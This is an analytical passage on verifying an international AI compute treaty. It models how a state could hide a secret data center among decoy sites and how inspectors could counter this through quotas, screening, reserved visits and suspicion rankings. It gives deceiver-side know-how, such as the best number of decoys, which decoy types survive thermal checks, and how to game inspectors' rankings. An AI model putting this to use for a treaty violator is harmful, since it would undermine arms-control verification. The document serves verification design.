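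At the high estimate of $10 million per inspection, a new 10 MW mine would have a ratio of 0.5 to 1.4, so the deceiver might spend less than the inspectorate. But that estimate is mostly fixed costs that the inspectorate would pay with or without the decoy. Political concessions could make a bigger difference. If a host could extract concessions worth $50 million for opening an empty 10 MW shell, as North Korea may have done at Kumchang-ri, the ratio would fall to between 0.2 and 0.6.

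### Weighing decoys against the hidden project

The exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the deceiver is trying to protect. According to *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on decoys in computer security, deception is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it prevents, whatever it costs the other side. The paper also points out that a defender can't outspend an adversary who places almost unlimited value on the target, so decoys are then useful mainly for delaying the adversary and gathering intelligence. A government that fears a rival's secret AI project is that kind of adversary, because a $1 million bill would not stop it from sending inspectors.

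For a state that hides a real data center among decoys, the condition is:

Fall in the chance of detection × value of the hidden project > cost of the decoys

The simplest case has *K* inspections and *N* equally suspicious sites, exactly one of which is real. Inspectors have no reason to prefer any site, so they choose at random:

Chance of finding the real site = *K* ÷ *N*, or certainty if *K* is at least *N*

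With *d* decoys = *K* ÷ (*N* + *d*)

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a store of spent nuclear fuel in sealed casks, where opening a single cask could provide enough plutonium for a weapon. If one of 100 seals is broken, inspectors who check 50 have a 50% chance of finding it. Unlike the operator of a fuel store, who can't easily add casks, a deceiver can add buildings.

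If inspectors can visit three sites and only three are suspect, they are certain to find the real one. If the state adds three decoys, their chance of finding it falls to 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. At an assumed $150 million each, the decoys cost $450 million, so they are worth building only if the hidden project is worth more than $450 million ÷ 0.5 = $900 million.

A large project would easily meet that threshold. A 100 MW data center costs $3.8 billion, and a state that built one in secret would presumably expect at least that much benefit from it. The state would want more than three decoys, although each one helps less than the last. The first cuts the chance of detection by 25 percentage points, the third by 10 and the sixth by about 4. If the project is worth $3.8 billion, the sixth decoy is worth $158 million, slightly more than its price, but the seventh is worth only $127 million. The state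 would do best to build six, which would leave the inspectors a one in three chance of detecting the project.

Decoys help much less if inspectors already have too many suspect sites to inspect. With 30 suspect sites and three inspections, the chance of finding the real one is 10%. Adding three decoys would lower it to 9.1%, so the project would have to be worth almost $50 billion to justify them.

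The deceiver also does worse if it splits the secret project between two sites. With two real sites among six suspects, three random visits have an 80% chance of finding at least one.

### What an inspection slot is worth

If inspectors can make unlimited visits, the three decoys in the example achieve almost nothing. Three more visits restore certainty for about $3 million, while the deceiver has spent $450 million. If the inspecting side values stopping the project at $3.8 billion, a $1 million visit is worthwhile whenever the chance that a site is real exceeds about 0.03%.

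When visits are capped, inspectors can't buy an extra one when a new suspect site appears, even if the visit would be cheap. Avenhaus and Krieger treat the number of inspections as fixed in their models because governments set it by agreement and provide the budget to match.

The value of one more slot is:

Value of stopping the project ÷ number of suspect sites

With six suspect sites, a fourth inspection slot would raise the chance of detection from one half to two thirds. That increase would be worth about $630 million, hundreds of times the cost of using the slot. Before the state added decoys, a fourth slot would have been worth nothing because three visits already covered every site. With 100 suspect sites, an extra slot would still be worth $38 million.

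The size of the quota therefore matters far more than the cost of a visit. The next table starts with three suspect sites and shows how many $150 million decoys the deceiver would need to lower the chance of detection from 100% to 50%. The three quotas are the Soviet and American figures from the test-ban talks and the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Inspections a year | Decoys needed | Cost of decoys | Project value needed |
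|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $450 million | $0.9 billion |
| 7 | 11 | $1.65 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 20 | 37 | $5.55 billion | $11.1 billion |

With a quota of 20, the first 17 decoys have no effect because inspectors can still visit every site. No number of $150 million decoys would then be worth building to protect a $3.8 billion project. The deceiver might get around this by surrounding a 100 MW site with small decoys, since a quota usually limits the number of visits, whatever the size of the site. Thirty-seven empty 10 MW shells would cost about $0.4 to $1.1 billion. Inspectors could respond by visiting the largest sites first.

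Negotiators could compare draft agreements this way before signing one. *The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement* treats any set of inspection rules as a game between two sides with directly opposed interests, and uses the value of that game, called the upper risk, to compare proposals. For the simple case here, a similar measure is the chance that the real site escapes when the deceiver chooses the best number of decoys.

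### How much screening helps

Inspectors don't have to treat every suspect site alike. Suppose that screening checks expose each decoy with an independent chance of 80%, never dismiss the real site, and leave the two innocent sites in doubt. The number of decoys that survive varies:

| Decoys left | Chance of this outcome | Chance of finding the real site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 75% |
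| 2 | 9.6% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50% |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives a chance of detection of about 86%. The three decoys therefore lower that chance by 14 percentage points instead of 50, and the hidden project would have to be worth about $3.3 billion to justify spending the same $450 million. If screening also dismissed each innocent site 80% of the time, the chance of detection would rise to 98%, and the project would have to be worth $29 billion. Running all four checks on all six sites would cost less than $500,000.

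No single check has to be that good, because three independent checks that expose 50%, 40% and 33% of decoys would together expose 80%. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as largely independent sources of evidence, but consider it unclear how effective each one is. Decoys that share a design could also share a flaw. If that flaw exposed either all three decoys or none, the average chance of detection would be 90%, but the screening would not help at all one time in five.

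Screening can also dismiss the real site by mistake. With the 80% exposure rate, screening still works better than random visits as long as it wrongly dismisses the real site less than 42% of the time. A verifier with few inspection slots can therefore tolerate fairly unreliable screening, although a cheat who knew the tests would try to make the real site fail them.

Military planners face a similar choice when an enemy uses dummy targets. *Is it wise to protect false targets?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2011) analyzes an attacker who cannot tell real targets from false ones. In many cases, the attacker does better by striking twice, first with minimal effort to destroy as many false targets as possible, then with all remaining resources against the targets still standing. Screening sites, for example with satellite images, serves the same purpose as the first strike but doesn't damage innocent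 sites.

The next table uses the same example and the earlier cost estimates to show how much the hidden project must be worth to justify three decoys of each kind, with three inspections and three original suspects.

| Kind of decoy | 10 MW, no screening | 10 MW, 80% exposed | 100 MW, no screening | 100 MW, 80% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | $60–186 million | $220–670 million | $0.6–1.8 billion | $2.2–6.5 billion |
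| Powered shell | $204–408 million | $740 million–1.5 billion | $1.9–3.6 billion | $6.9–13 billion |
| New mine | $30–84 million | $110–300 million | $0.3–0.6 billion | $1.0–2.2 billion |
| Cost of a real data center | $380 million | $380 million | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |

Without screening, a state that valued its data center at what it cost would find nearly every kind of decoy of the same size worth building to protect it. With screening, the powered shell would no longer be worth building, the empty shell might be, and the new mine still would be. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from the project would value it at much more than the cost of the hardware, and could justify building any of these decoys.

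The table uses one exposure rate for all decoys, which is unfair to the powered shell. A thermal image would expose most empty shells but few heated ones. What matters to the deceiver is the cost per decoy that survives:

Cost per surviving decoy = cost of one decoy ÷ chance that it survives screening

If an empty 10 MW shell survives 10% of the time, each survivor costs $100 million to $310 million, compared with $57 million to $113 million for a powered shell that survives 60% of the time. A deceiver who expects good thermal coverage may therefore spend less per surviving decoy by building powered shells, even though each one costs more to build.

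### The size at which a decoy costs less than a visit

A decoy gets cheaper as it gets smaller, while even a small site needs inspectors to travel there. At some size the two costs are equal:

Break-even size = cost of an inspection ÷ decoy cost per megawatt

If an inspection costs $1 million and a decoy costs an assumed $3 million per megawatt, near the top of the range for an empty shell, a decoy of about 0.33 MW costs as much to build as to inspect. That is enough power for roughly 300 H100 chips. A smaller decoy costs less to build than to inspect.

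The treaty's threshold determines whether such a small site matters. The table uses 1.22 kilowatts per chip and the same two prices.

| Smallest cluster that matters | Power | Cost of a decoy | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 0.02 MW | $0.06 million | 0.06 |
| 100 H100s | 0.12 MW | $0.37 million | 0.37 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.2 MW | $3.7 million | 3.7 |
| 10,000 H100s | 12 MW | $37 million | 37 |

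The deceiver would have the advantage near the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft and *A Narrow Path*, but not near the threshold in *Keep the Future Human*. With the other cost estimates, the break-even size is 0.3–1 MW for an empty shell, 0.15–0.3 MW for a powered shell, and 0.7–2 MW for a new mine.

These sizes are probably too large. A small site would need a shorter visit, and if that visit cost $340,000, the break-even size would fall to 0.11 MW. Part of a decoy's cost is also fixed, whatever its size. If every decoy cost $0.5 million plus $3 million per megawatt, the break-even size for a $1 million visit would halve to 0.17 MW. If the fixed part exceeded $1 million, no decoy would be cheaper than that visit.

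A more serious problem for the deceiver is that nobody may notice a small decoy. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW worldwide. The United States alone has millions of ordinary commercial customers whose electricity use looks like that of a 0.1 MW data center. If inspectors could visit 20 of 1,000 suspected sites, they would have a 2% chance of finding a secret cluster. Adding 100 decoys at $0.37 million each would lower that chance only to 1.8%, which would justify the $37 million cost only if the hidden project were worth at least about $20 billion.

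A low threshold helps a deceiver mainly by making ordinary buildings suspicious. Small decoys become worth building only if the verifier can use another source, such as complete chip records, to narrow the suspects to a short list. The deceiver would then have to create false records as well as decoys.

### Lookalikes that cost almost nothing

The calculations above don't apply to a mine or data center that already exists, because the state only has to stop the verifier from clearing it, for example by answering questions vaguely or withholding electricity records.

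Suppose the state has ten cryptocurrency mines that the verifier would normally dismiss, and spends $100,000 on each to make it look suspicious. If the verifier can inspect three sites and originally had three suspects, its chance of finding the real site falls from 100% to 3 ÷ 13, or 23%. The disguises cost $1 million in total and pay off if the hidden project is worth more than $1.3 million, which any secret data center would be.

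Even if screening cleared 80% of the mines, the average chance of detection would rise only to 64%. Screening might clear fewer, because the best checks on a mine require its owner's records. The number of lookalikes limits this tactic. A state with only two mines could not lower the chance of detection below 60%, and it gains nothing from a mine that inspectors already considered suspicious.

The agreement could allow inspectors to make routine visits to large mines and data centers without using up their quota of challenge inspections. Visiting all ten mines would cost about $10 million, ten times what the state spent, so the exchange ratio would favor the deceiver. But the visits would undo the damage to detection as long as inspectors returned from time to time.

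### What inspection games assume

Game theorists have studied limited inspections since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can examine a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or earthquakes that might be nuclear tests. Dresher recognized that a violator might tamper with the "statistical universe" the inspector samples from. Decoys do this by adding false items.

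In the basic version of Dresher's game, which von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates and extends, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. The violator cheats at most once and can count the inspections already used. If the inspector checks during the violation, the violator is certain to lose. With a payoff of 1 for successful cheating, −1 for getting caught and 0 for obeying the rules, the violator's expected payoff from *m* inspections over *n* periods is:

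C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. With three inspections over three periods, the violator has nothing to gain. With three over six periods, the violator's expected gain is 10 ÷ 42, or about 0.24. In the six-period case, the inspector should check the first period with probability 16 ÷ 42, or 38%, instead of the 50% that an even spread would suggest, because a violator who sees the inspections running out will wait.

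Inspectors therefore have a reason to save some visits when decoys appear early in the year. If they use all their visits by March, a cheat can switch on the real site in April without fear of a challenge inspection. Dresher's game is only loosely comparable to the decoy problem, however, because its number of periods is fixed and neither player can pay to add more.

Later models allow for mistakes by the inspector. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which an inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Unlike in an ordinary test, the inspected party may manipulate the data.

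Avenhaus and Krieger assume that both sides lose when an inspector accuses a party that obeyed the rules. That makes sense for the operator of a nuclear plant, who would lose working time and reputation. But a decoy's owner has paid to cause the false alarm and hopes to benefit from it. In a model of decoys, the false alarm would be a gain for the inspected party, and a strategy that assumed both sides wanted to avoid it could fail.

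The closest formal model of decoys comes from military defense research. *False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) considers a defender who divides a budget between building false targets and protecting one real target. The attacker can't tell the real target from the false ones and decides how many to attack. A state with a secret data center has a similar choice between building decoys and hiding the real site better.

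The chance of detection then has two parts:

Chance of detection = chance that the real site is on the list of suspects × *K* ÷ (*N* + *d*)

The second part applies when the real site is on the list. If the chance of that is only 50%, three decoys lower the chance of detection from 50% to 25%, and the project must be worth $1.8 billion to justify them, twice as much as before. Spending the $450 million on concealment instead would be just as effective if it halved the chance that analysts noticed the real site. Decoys are therefore most useful to a state that doubts it can hide a large facility.

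Game theory also explains why a modest fall in detection can matter. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection probably won't deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. A state that would otherwise comply should cheat with decoys only if:

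Chance of escape × gain > chance of detection × penalty + cost of decoys

If the state stands to gain $3.8 billion and builds three decoys at $150 million each, a 50% chance of detection deters it only if the penalty exceeds $2.9 billion. If screening raises the chance to 86%, a penalty of about $90 million is enough. The $900 million threshold in the original example applies when the only penalty is losing the project.

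For a state that has already decided to cheat, a heavier penalty makes decoys more attractive, because they reduce the chance of being punished. Giving such a state another chance to comply, for instance through an amnesty for states that declare a secret site, might work better than raising the penalty again.

Inspectors can also gain by committing to a plan. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) found that announcing an inspection strategy and credibly committing to it can deter violations with certainty if the chance of detection is above a threshold. In von Stengel's version, the inspector commits to a random schedule, and the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Decoys threaten both results because they can push the chance of detection below the threshold or use up the remaining inspections. A verifier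 could commit to holding back a few inspections until the end of the year, even if suspicious buildings appear earlier.

### Attention, learning and unequal suspicion

Decoys may lead rival intelligence agencies to watch the whole country more closely. In the example, three decoys halve the chance that inspectors choose the real site. If the extra attention doubles the chance that analysts find that site, from 40% to 80%, the overall chance of detection stays at 40% and the deceiver has wasted $450 million.

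This could easily happen, because a decoy works only by persuading foreign analysts that the state has a secret AI project. The effect would be weaker for a country that its rivals already watch as closely as they can, such as China or the United States. Analysts watching such a country have no spare time, so inspecting decoys would leave them less time for the real site.

Inspecting one state can also leave fewer resources for inspecting another. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) studies how an inspector should divide limited staff, equipment or time among several independent parties. Two allies, however, might coordinate, and one could build decoys while the other hid the real data center. Giving each country a separate inspection quota would not help if the same small team had to fill both.

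Inspectors also learn from each visit. Suppose all three decoys have the same design, and inspectors who have seen one can recognize the others. Three visits then have a 68% chance of finding the real site, compared with 50% if inspectors learn nothing. The project would have to be worth $1.4 billion to justify the decoys. The deceiver could make each decoy different to prevent inspectors from recognizing them, but would lose the savings from repeating a design.

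Time helps the inspectors even more. If the quota renews each year and nobody builds new decoys, three visits in the second year cover the remaining sites, and inspectors are certain to find the real one. To keep the chance of discovery at 50% a year, the deceiver would have to make three more sites look suspicious every year, and the secret project would still have only a 3% chance of lasting five years.

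A decoy therefore suits a project that can finish within a year, such as a 10^27 FLOP training run on 100,000 H100e.

Governments may also change the rules once they discover they have been fooled. Baker notes that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this led policymakers to greatly strengthen nuclear verification. A few exposed decoys could similarly persuade governments to raise the quota. But amending the rules takes time, and the state that built the decoys may have a vote.

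The model's least realistic assumption is that all sites look equally suspicious. Suppose analysts believe that six sites have a 35%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 10% chance of being the real one. If these estimates are accurate, visiting the three most likely sites gives a 70% chance of finding the real one, compared with 50% for three sites chosen at random.

A deceiver could exploit this ranking by making the decoys look more suspicious than the real site. If the three decoys took the top three places, inspectors who followed the ranking would have no chance of finding the real site. If they instead visited the two most suspicious sites and chose the third at random from the other four, they would have a 25% chance in this worst case. If the ranking was accurate, the same plan would give them a 66% chance, only four percentage points less than following the ranking completely.
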